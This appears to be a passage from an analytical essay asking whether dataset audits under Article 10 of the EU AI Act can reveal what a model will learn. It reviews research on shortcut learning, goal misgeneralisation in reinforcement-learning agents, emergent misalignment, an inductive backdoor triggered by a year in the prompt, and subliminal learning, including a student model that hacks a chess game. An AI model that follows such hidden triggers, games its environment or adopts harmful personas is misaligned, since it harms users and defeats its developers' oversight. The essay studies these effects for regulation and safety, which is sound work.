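Testing attributes separately can also miss shortcuts, because two attributes can each have a utility of zero and still reveal the label together, as the paired code words do in the artificial version of SNLI. A provider could test each pair as a single attribute, but 40 attributes make 780 pairs, and most pairs would have few examples of each combination.

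Finally, measuring utility and detectability does not distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign of disease, which should also predict the label and be visible in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave it to experts to decide which attributes a model may use. This is easy for image height, which does not cause melanoma, but harder for age. Age had the highest utility of the patient attributes in the skin audit, and a dermatologist might reasonably take it into account. Yang and colleagues make the same point about sex, which causes some differences in disease, such as in the risk of breast cancer. They suggest that a model should rely on such an attribute only as much as its true causal effect justifies. Applying that standard requires an estimate of the effect, and the correlation in the training data may be a poor guide to it.

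## Why can data that pass every check still teach the wrong rule?

A dataset audit examines examples and labels, so its result is the same whichever model a developer later trains on them. Even a perfect audit therefore cannot detect differences between models trained on the same data.

Suppose every pneumonia patient's X-ray at a hospital has a metal token in the corner, and no healthy patient's does. A model could base its answers on the lungs or on the token. Both rules give the right answer for every image, so an internal test can't distinguish them. An audit might well find the token, but it couldn't show which rule a model will learn. Collecting another million X-rays from this hospital would only add images for which both rules give the same answer.

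### How rare exceptions get lost

In practice, the intended rule and the wrong one usually disagree on some cases. Suppose they disagree on one X-ray in 1,000. The chance that a random sample of n X-rays contains no such image is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 X-rays. A provider needs about 3,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of having even one image that distinguishes the rules.

A single image of a healthy patient with a token may not help much. Someone cleaning the data could take it for a labelling mistake, and a provider trying to make its data free of errors might remove it.

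The test score hardly changes either. If the lung rule is always right, the token rule is right 99.9% of the time. Real models also make other mistakes, and if a model is about 90% accurate, chance alone can easily shift its score on 3,000 images by a full percentage point, enough to hide the 0.1-point difference between the rules. To test on 100 exceptions, the provider would need about 100,000 randomly chosen X-rays. Yet at another hospital, where the rules disagreed on 300 X-rays in 1,000, the token rule would be right only 70% of the time.

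### Same data, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where a model needs the spurious cue to get the best score. The made-up hospital is an example of structural conflict, because the drain rule scored higher than the lung rule. In such a case, we would expect identically trained models to have the same defect. If the rules score equally well, which one a model learns can depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers the network starts from.

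To check for this, the researchers trained the same model several times with different random starting points. They confirmed that the versions scored about the same on the usual test, then ran stress tests, which examine a model's behaviour for a particular weakness.

One of their medical cases was a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. It used the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals routinely measure most patients' creatinine in the morning and take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. Kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day (2.2% to 2.4%). But where staff had taken a creatinine sample, the rate was 5.4% to 6.2% before noon and 8.8% to 9.2% after noon.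 A model can therefore use the time of day as a sign of risk, although another hospital may schedule its blood tests differently.

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifteen versions of the model, using three types of network with five starting points each. Their scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

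Two versions of the model differed only in their starting point. Moving early-morning records to the evening led one version to withdraw 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, but only 646 were the same. Some of the removed tests contain real information about a patient's health, so not every withdrawn warning was a mistake. Still, the two versions clearly relied on the cues in different ways.

An audit of the records could have found the link between time of day and kidney injury, but it would have found the same link for all fifteen versions, since they learned from the same records. Deleting the time would not necessarily have removed the cue. A version trained without it scored 36.8, so the model evidently didn't need the time to do well. But the researchers could still predict the time of day from that version's internal activity with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records revealed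 it.

They also found that ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the usual test. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match actual rates of disease. Two of the versions had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. Few developers would notice such a difference, since Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 medical-imaging studies they reviewed.

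D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT on MNLI. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of its standard tests, but these scores had almost no relationship with their scores on HANS, the test set for word overlap (a rank correlation of 0.07). A developer who picked the version with the best standard score would probably not have picked the one that relied least on word overlap. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad conclude more generally in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that performance on the training source can't identify the model that will do best elsewhere without further assumptions.

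### Simple and available cues

Random starting points explain only part of the choice. Training also has systematic preferences, and one of them is for simple rules.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

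The preference for simple features can even lower accuracy on the usual test. In another experiment, the researchers gave networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and scored 100%.

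In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a model can extract it (its availability). They trained a network on images containing a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the larger shape. When the size difference was large enough, it did so even if that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

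They found the same pattern in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time, but networks relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would have.

A data audit can measure predictivity directly. It can also estimate availability, as the skin-image audit did by training networks to recognise each attribute. But availability depends partly on the model, as the stars-and-moons example showed. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks favoured the more available feature more strongly, while linear models showed little preference.

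### When the intended rule is perfect

A model can rely on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong even when the intended rule is always right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows this using deliberately easy tasks in which the intended feature always predicts the label. It traces this reliance to two kinds of skew that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. In easy tasks without either skew, the linear models it studied did not rely on the spurious feature.

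Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give an example with numbers. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers:

- one number was always equal to the label, which was either 1 or −1;
- another was a shortcut, equal to ten times the label in 90% of examples and minus ten times the label in the rest;
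- the other 298 were random noise.

A linear model trained on these examples classified all of them correctly. On test examples where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, the model scored below 40%, worse than guessing.

The usual loss for classification keeps falling as the model's answers become more confident, so training never quite stops adjusting the weights. In a linear model, this eventually leads to the boundary with the widest margin, the one that separates the classes most clearly for a given total size of the weights. Because the shortcut's values are ten times larger than the perfect feature's, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those by memorising their noise.

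On new examples from the training source, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut worked and about 30% of the time where it did not. It would therefore score about 84% on an internal test, which might look respectable to a developer who did not know that a perfect score was possible.

Puli and colleagues also designed losses that penalise a model for being too confident about an example. These encourage similar margins on all examples, which a model can't achieve by relying on a cue that works for only some of them. The new losses reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks, with no change to the training data. The same dataset can therefore teach a worse or better rule depending on the loss function, which a data audit doesn't examine.

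Newer work suggests that wide margins are only part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data in which most examples share a spurious cue. The networks learn the features of these large groups faster, and those features keep more influence after training. This can happen even when the loss controls the margin. That influence depends on how much examples vary within each group, as well as on the group's size. The mathematics covers only linear networks, but experiments with larger networks gave similar results.

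### When more data helps

More data can't help if two rules agree on everything the source produces. If one predicts better, the amount of data does matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Imagine having to send someone a list of labels as briefly as possible. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels, then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The part of the total cost that depends on the rule is

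L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictions. The theory is that training tends to find the rule with the lowest total. Here is a made-up example for pneumonia:

| Rule based on | L (bits) | D (bits per example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | 100 | 0.11 |
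| The lungs | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| The lungs and many details specific to each hospital | 10,000 | 0 |

With fewer than 9,000 X-rays, the token rule has the lowest total. Between 9,000 and 900,000, the lung rule does, and above 900,000, the rule that also uses hospital details does. So adding data can first eliminate a simple shortcut and later favor a complicated one. If two rules have the same D, however, the simpler one has the lower total no matter how many examples there are.

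Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The theory predicted how many examples it would take for networks to switch between cues, and its predictions correlated closely with the actual numbers (0.976). But they built these images so that they could separate the cues and estimate the length in bits of the rule for using each. A provider with real X-rays doesn't have a list of the available rules or their lengths.

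This matters for Article 10(2)(e), which requires an assessment of the quantity of data needed. In *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, Liza analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and argued that no theory can determine precisely how much data a real AI system needs. That still seems right, but it undermines the duty less than Liza suggests. A provider can assess quantity without calculating an exact number, for instance by training on increasing amounts of data and measuring performance on an external test. An internal score alone would not be enough, because it could keep rising while the model shifted from relying on the lungs to relying on hospital details.

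### Is every telltale word spurious?

Even if the data can't show which rule a model will learn, perhaps an auditor could at least list the spurious correlations in them. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argued that in language tasks that require real understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" should not by itself reveal whether a film review is positive, because it could be negated or meant sarcastically.

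A statistical test could search for giveaway words by counting how often each word appears with each label and flagging any imbalance. But people who write examples have habits in their word choice, so any realistic dataset will fail the test for some words. A larger dataset will usually fail for more words, because the test can detect smaller imbalances.

Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label. For example, reviews that mention a popular director may be mostly positive, but replacing the name would not turn praise into criticism. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half the reviews containing "not" use it to turn praise into criticism ("not good") and half use it to do the reverse ("not bad"). The word then appears equally often in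 positive and negative reviews, yet deleting it would change the label every time.

Eisenstein concluded that almost every word will have some correlation with the label, so deciding which correlations are a threat takes knowledge of the subject. This position is more useful to a regulator than counting every correlation as a fault, because no provider could meet that standard, and even a dataset with perfectly balanced words could still teach a model to ignore "not".

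### What a certificate would have to assume

The same difficulty arises outside language. In the made-up hospital, a chest drain was a strong sign of a collapsed lung. Suppose a visible gap between the lung and the chest wall had the same statistical link with the diagnosis. The model should then learn to use the gap but not the drain. Telling the two signs apart requires knowing that air around the lung causes the gap, while doctors insert a drain because they have already found the air.

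Nobody can certify from the data alone that a dataset is free of spurious correlations. The certifier also needs a causal account of what produces the label and the visible features, and of which causal links will hold wherever the system is used. Providers could include this account in the assumptions that Article 10(2)(d) requires. The certifier could then state, for example, that "given these assumptions, none of the following forty attributes predicts the diagnosis by more than a stated amount". That would be useful, but attributes missing from the list could still predict the diagnosis, and the assumptions could be wrong.

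### Breaking the tie

Data checks can still help, though the argument shows that they can't be sufficient. The argument assumes a fixed dataset, but a provider that finds the metal token can add X-rays of healthy patients with tokens and sick patients without them. A model that predicts illness from the token then makes mistakes in training, and its loss rises.

Changes to the data that leave the correlation intact can also help. When Hermann and colleagues removed colour or patches from the backgrounds of bird photographs, networks got better at recognising birds against the wrong kind of background. The background predicted the label as well as before but was less available to the networks.

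But a few counterexamples may not be enough. Someone checking Puli and colleagues' dataset would have found correct labels, a feature that always predicted them, and about 100 exceptions to the shortcut, yet the model learned the shortcut.

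## Do data duties reach goals learned from reward?

Reinforcement learning often starts without a dataset to audit. The agent acts, training makes the rewarded actions more likely, and the agent acts again. Its data are records of these attempts, called episodes, which show what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it received and what happened next. Developers write the simulator and the reward, but the agent's behaviour partly determines which situations appear in the data. For instance, an agent that dies at the first obstacle produces no data about the rest of the level. Every change to the agent therefore changes the data it learns from, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

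### A coin that never moved

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

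The training levels varied, but always with the coin in the same place. The researchers therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

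Variety helped less in a similar game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A general rule about how much variety is enough would therefore be hard to write.

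Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training data gave no reason to prefer either. This was a failure only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

In the last game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

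### Applying the duties to CoinRun

A video game is not a high-risk AI system, but we can apply the wording of Article 10 to it. An error check would find nothing, because the reward was correct in every episode. An examination for bias would also find nothing, because the game has no groups of people to compare and a missed coin harms nobody. On the broad reading of "bias", the examination might find one in the case of a hospital delivery robot that had learned to go to the end of the corridor instead of to the patient.

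The levels were representative if the intended purpose was a game in which the coin is always at the end, but not if it was a game in which the coin can be anywhere. Only a requirement to vary the coin's position, a version of the duty to cover rare combinations, would have helped.

That duty would be much easier to meet here than in a hospital. A simulator can put the coin anywhere, so nobody has to search through thousands of X-rays for the rare cases. The problem was also easy to discover before training, since someone had written the code that placed the coin. But a list of everything that stays the same in a simulator would be very long. Shah and colleagues see a core difficulty in anticipating which kinds of variety will matter once a system is in use.

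Even a provider that noticed the fixed coin could not have predicted from the episodes which wrong goal the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic typically gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to keep moving right, although both learned from the same episodes.

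### When the agent changes its own data

Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent gains one point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. A shield earns no points but destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

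One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. The feedback had been correct throughout, because apples always earned reward and shields never did. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

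Article 10(4) might have helped here, because it requires data to reflect the setting in which the system will be used. A provider that compared the two settings could have noticed that episodes would be eight times longer in use than in training.

It is harder to see how a data check could have prevented the problem in another of their games, where the agent earns reward by chopping down trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left. At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that there were usually ten trees, and chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the game, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few were left. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still wiped them out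 and could never recover.

Early episodes contained plenty of trees because the agent was incompetent. An auditor who examined those episodes would have found correct rewards and no sign of deforestation. Data showing what happens when trees are scarce did not exist until the agent had made them scarce. Someone could have foreseen the problem from the simulator's regrowth rule, but that would have meant checking the code instead of the episodes.

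### Goals left over from earlier training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training, each with its own data or rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how earlier stages affect an agent's final goals. The agents moved through small mazes containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it.

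The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each, then copied these agents and trained each copy on a second object, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They later trained others with a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents.

The researchers measured each agent's preferences by putting it in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had shapes that no agent had seen in training.

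Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, much as chess players are rated. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences outside training, even though nobody had chosen them.

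Some features also influenced the agents more than others. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well for both agents. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. The two studies used different networks and objects, so the data alone evidently don't determine which feature an agent will pursue.

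A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model explains how the stages interact. Suppose every colour and shape starts with a value of zero, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both values equally until they add up to 2. The results depend on the agent's history:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
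| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the agent that trains on red diamonds first, red and diamond are each worth 1 after that stage, so a red cross is already worth 1. The second stage only has to add another 1, which it splits equally between red and cross. Red ends up at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, while diamond stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

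The real agents followed this pattern. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, whether or not the two objects shared a feature. If they did, the second stage strengthened the shared feature, and the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. In that case, swapping the stages could change the agent's final values considerably. Without a shared feature, the order made little difference, and in the simplified model it makes none.

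The first three agents in the table finished their training on red crosses. An auditor who checked only the final stage would have found the same kind of mazes and the same correct rewards each time, although the agents had learned different goals.

### Predicting goals from the training history

This doesn't make the agents' goals unpredictable. Brown and Young's full model allows some features to gain value faster than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. They fitted its 57 settings to the preferences of all 298 agents and compared it with two restricted versions:

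| What the model takes into account | Preferences predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| All stages, in order | 87.7% |
| All stages, but not their order | 87.1% |
| The last stage only | 77.3% |

The comparison supports keeping a record of the whole training process, because that record contains information that a check of the final data would miss. Knowing the order of the stages added little on average, so even an unordered list of what an agent had trained on would be useful. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered all three figures (to 79.0%, 78.6% and 71.7%) but did not change their ranking.

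The percentages come from the same agents used to fit the model, which could make the model look better than it is. However, its error was barely larger for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than random guessing did.

But a provider couldn't make such predictions from records alone. Brown and Young had to observe the behaviour of many trained agents to learn, for instance, that crosses matter more than black objects. They also used simple mazes, one type of network and one training run for most combinations of stages. Language models can at least be built to depend on earlier training in a similar way. For *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model in which reward training on questions with one label cut accuracy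 on identical questions with another label from 40% to zero.

### Is a simulator a dataset?

Article 10 applies only to agents that count as high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that it is often uncertain whether agents with many possible uses are high-risk. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

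For high-risk agents, Article 10(1) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies its criteria to training, validation and testing data sets "whenever such data sets are used". The Act doesn't define "data set", but it defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and episodes seem to meet that definition. Shah and colleagues likewise describe the dataset in reinforcement learning as the inputs used to calculate training adjustments. But the collection of episodes doesn't exist before training, changes as the agent improves, and may never be stored.

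The wording fits some parts of the process better than others:

| Part of the process | Does Article 10 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Stored human judgements of an agent's outputs | Almost certainly, because they are labelled examples |
| Test episodes | Probably, because they serve as data for an independent evaluation |
| Training episodes | Arguably, because they fit the parameters, though not as a fixed set |
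| Simulator | Not as a dataset, but perhaps as a "data collection process" under paragraph 2(b) |
| Reward function | Not as a dataset, but perhaps as a "design choice" under paragraph 2(a) |

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 10 "presumes a finite dataset" that a provider can process before deployment. Their concern is privacy, because an agent may take in personal data during use before anyone can remove the names. The argument also applies to wrong objectives, since nobody can examine episodes that haven't happened yet. They also cite Article 17(1)(f), on providers' quality management, which refers to data operations performed before a system goes on the market. They see a gap because providers must keep assessing risks throughout a system's life, but the data duties largely apply before it reaches the market.

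This argument is strong for agents that keep learning after they are sold, like the one that chopped down the trees, but weaker for an agent that trains in a simulator and then stops learning. That agent has completed a finite number of episodes by the time it goes on sale, and the provider could have saved a sample of them for inspection.

"The relevant design choices" in paragraph 2(a) can arguably also be read broadly. The paragraph introduces its list with "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive. In reinforcement learning, many of the decisions that determine the data are in the code, including where the coin appears, how long an episode lasts and what earns a reward. If only stored data counted, a provider could avoid much of Article 10 by replacing its data with a simulator, which would be a strange result for a safety law.

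However, the design choices in paragraph 2(a) are part of dataset governance, so it would be a stretch to include decisions that don't affect the data directly, such as the type of network. The most plausible reading probably covers the simulator's settings and the reward, but not the whole training method. Even under that reading, the provider of a CoinRun agent would have to address its choice of where to put the coin, but paragraph 2(a) wouldn't expressly require it to move the coin.

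The rules on test data may therefore be more useful. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation, so test episodes from a simulator can qualify. If the test used new CoinRun levels from the same program, the coin would still be at the end and the agent would pass. But if coins could be anywhere in actual use, paragraph 4 would give a regulator grounds to object to that test.

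### Rewards based on human judgements

Developers can also base rewards on human judgements by asking people which of several outputs they prefer and training the system to produce outputs like the preferred ones. These comparisons are the easiest part of reinforcement learning to fit into Article 10, because a provider can check who made them, what instructions those people had and how often they disagreed.

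Shah and colleagues discuss a possible example, OpenAI's language model InstructGPT. Its developers used human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen so few harmful requests in training that "always give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the feedback itself may have been at fault, because the people comparing answers had been told to put helpfulness first and so may have preferred the harmful answers.

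Someone with access to the comparisons could count the harmful requests and check which answers people preferred. If there were hardly any such requests, the provider could add more. If people had preferred harmful answers, it could change the instructions and collect new comparisons. This data check can be very useful, but it wouldn't show which goal the model had learned.

### Whose training counts?

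Providers often build high-risk systems on models that other companies trained. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that "training data" could then mean only the data the provider used to adapt the model, or also the data used to train the original model. They think Article 10(2)(b) can be read more broadly, at least for the origin of personal data. The original developer must give the provider information needed to comply with the Act, but how much it must disclose about its training data depends partly on which meaning applies.

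Brown and Young's results support the broader reading. Suppose a provider buys an agent trained on blue diamonds and then trains it on red crosses. On the narrow reading, the provider would only have to check the mazes with red crosses, which would give no sign that the agent might still go after blue diamonds.

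## Can inspecting training text show what a language model will learn?

Unlike an agent's future episodes, a language model's training text already exists, so an inspector can read it. Developers usually train a base model on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set. This set is often a few thousand requests, each with the answer the developers want. Reading it can reveal a good deal, but in some documented cases the text contained little or no sign of what the model would learn.

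### Flawed code and broadly harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws without disclosing them. The model learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), these answers included calls to wipe out humanity, advice that users give themselves electric shocks, and violent suggestions for earning money fast.

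*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. A check that counted flaws in the answers would therefore have given the original insecure dataset and the educational one about the same score, although only the original produced a broadly harmful model.

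Other researchers have reproduced the effect with bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on the incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for inspectors to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. The models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of a set of general questions, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good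 advice.

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act would probably help here, because the answers are wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong answer. An expert checking the sample would still have to recognise the mistake. The expert would probably expect it to make the model give bad health advice, not recommend robbing banks, but a provider can correct the mistake without foreseeing all its effects.

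### The same text in different models

The harm a dataset does also depends on the model trained on it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although both were trained on the same text.

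Some of that difference may have other causes. Ministral also became less capable, which could explain some of its bad answers. The fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, so the training may have had less influence on it. But the other six models also differed, ranging from 0.079 to 0.306, and their size did not clearly explain the differences.

The format of the text also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. They also changed the format of a set of odd aesthetic preferences. The rewriting reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

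Searching training text for sinister topics can also be misleading. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents about villains, domination and similar themes. The fine-tuning did not reliably cause misalignment, even when they turned the documents into answers to suitable questions. When they fine-tuned on new questions and answers that another language model wrote based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4% in one model. The rate in that model was only 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based on random documents, so the topic did contribute.

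Researchers disagree about why the effect is so broad. One explanation is that a base model learns many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that responds most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

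Li and colleagues object that the fine-tuned models don't simply switch to an evil character. Their fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training prompts, and better on more distant ones. Models that were only told to be evil did not consistently show this pattern. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but fine-tuning could still work partly by strengthening a character.

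### Harmless records

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this.

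Another experiment used 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his fondness for Wagner's music. No single answer was harmful or identified him, but fine-tuning on the full set led the model to adopt Hitler's persona and give broadly harmful answers.

An error check might flag the old bird names as out of date, but it would not flag an answer that expressed a liking for Wagner. Someone who read all 90 answers might well guess whom they described, just as several factors together can reveal a student's ethnic origin. Guessing would be much harder if the answers were scattered among thousands of others.

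Even an inspector who noticed that the bird names were old couldn't tell what the model would learn from them. "Use old names for birds" and "it is the 19th century" fit every record equally well, so this is another case of underspecification. The trained model's behaviour showed which rule it had learned.

The same paper also describes a model fine-tuned on benevolent goals matching those of the good Terminator in the second film. When its prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. An inspector would have found only good goals in the fine-tuning data, because the model had learned about the earlier Terminator before fine-tuning.

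Other harmless-looking data can cause misalignment. One dataset consists of answers that express unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Such an answer does not seem to breach any data-quality duty.

### Numbers that carry a preference

The hardest case for an inspector is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. After removing any output not in the required number format, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor any text about owls.

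In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and 100,000 lists of numbers per teacher. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers, and the students did so in 42%. When the teacher was instead told to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, so they had mainly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it.

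A student can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that these related traits can increase more than the teacher's own trait. So even someone who knew exactly what the teacher had been told couldn't be sure what the student would learn.

The effect extends beyond simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated requests. They removed every example with words related to counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on the remaining answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% with a modified set-up. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%.

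Lists of numbers also passed on a tendency to cheat at chess from a teacher model to a student model. The student played against a program that it could beat only by hacking the game. It tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from non-cheating teachers.

### Why a shared starting point matters

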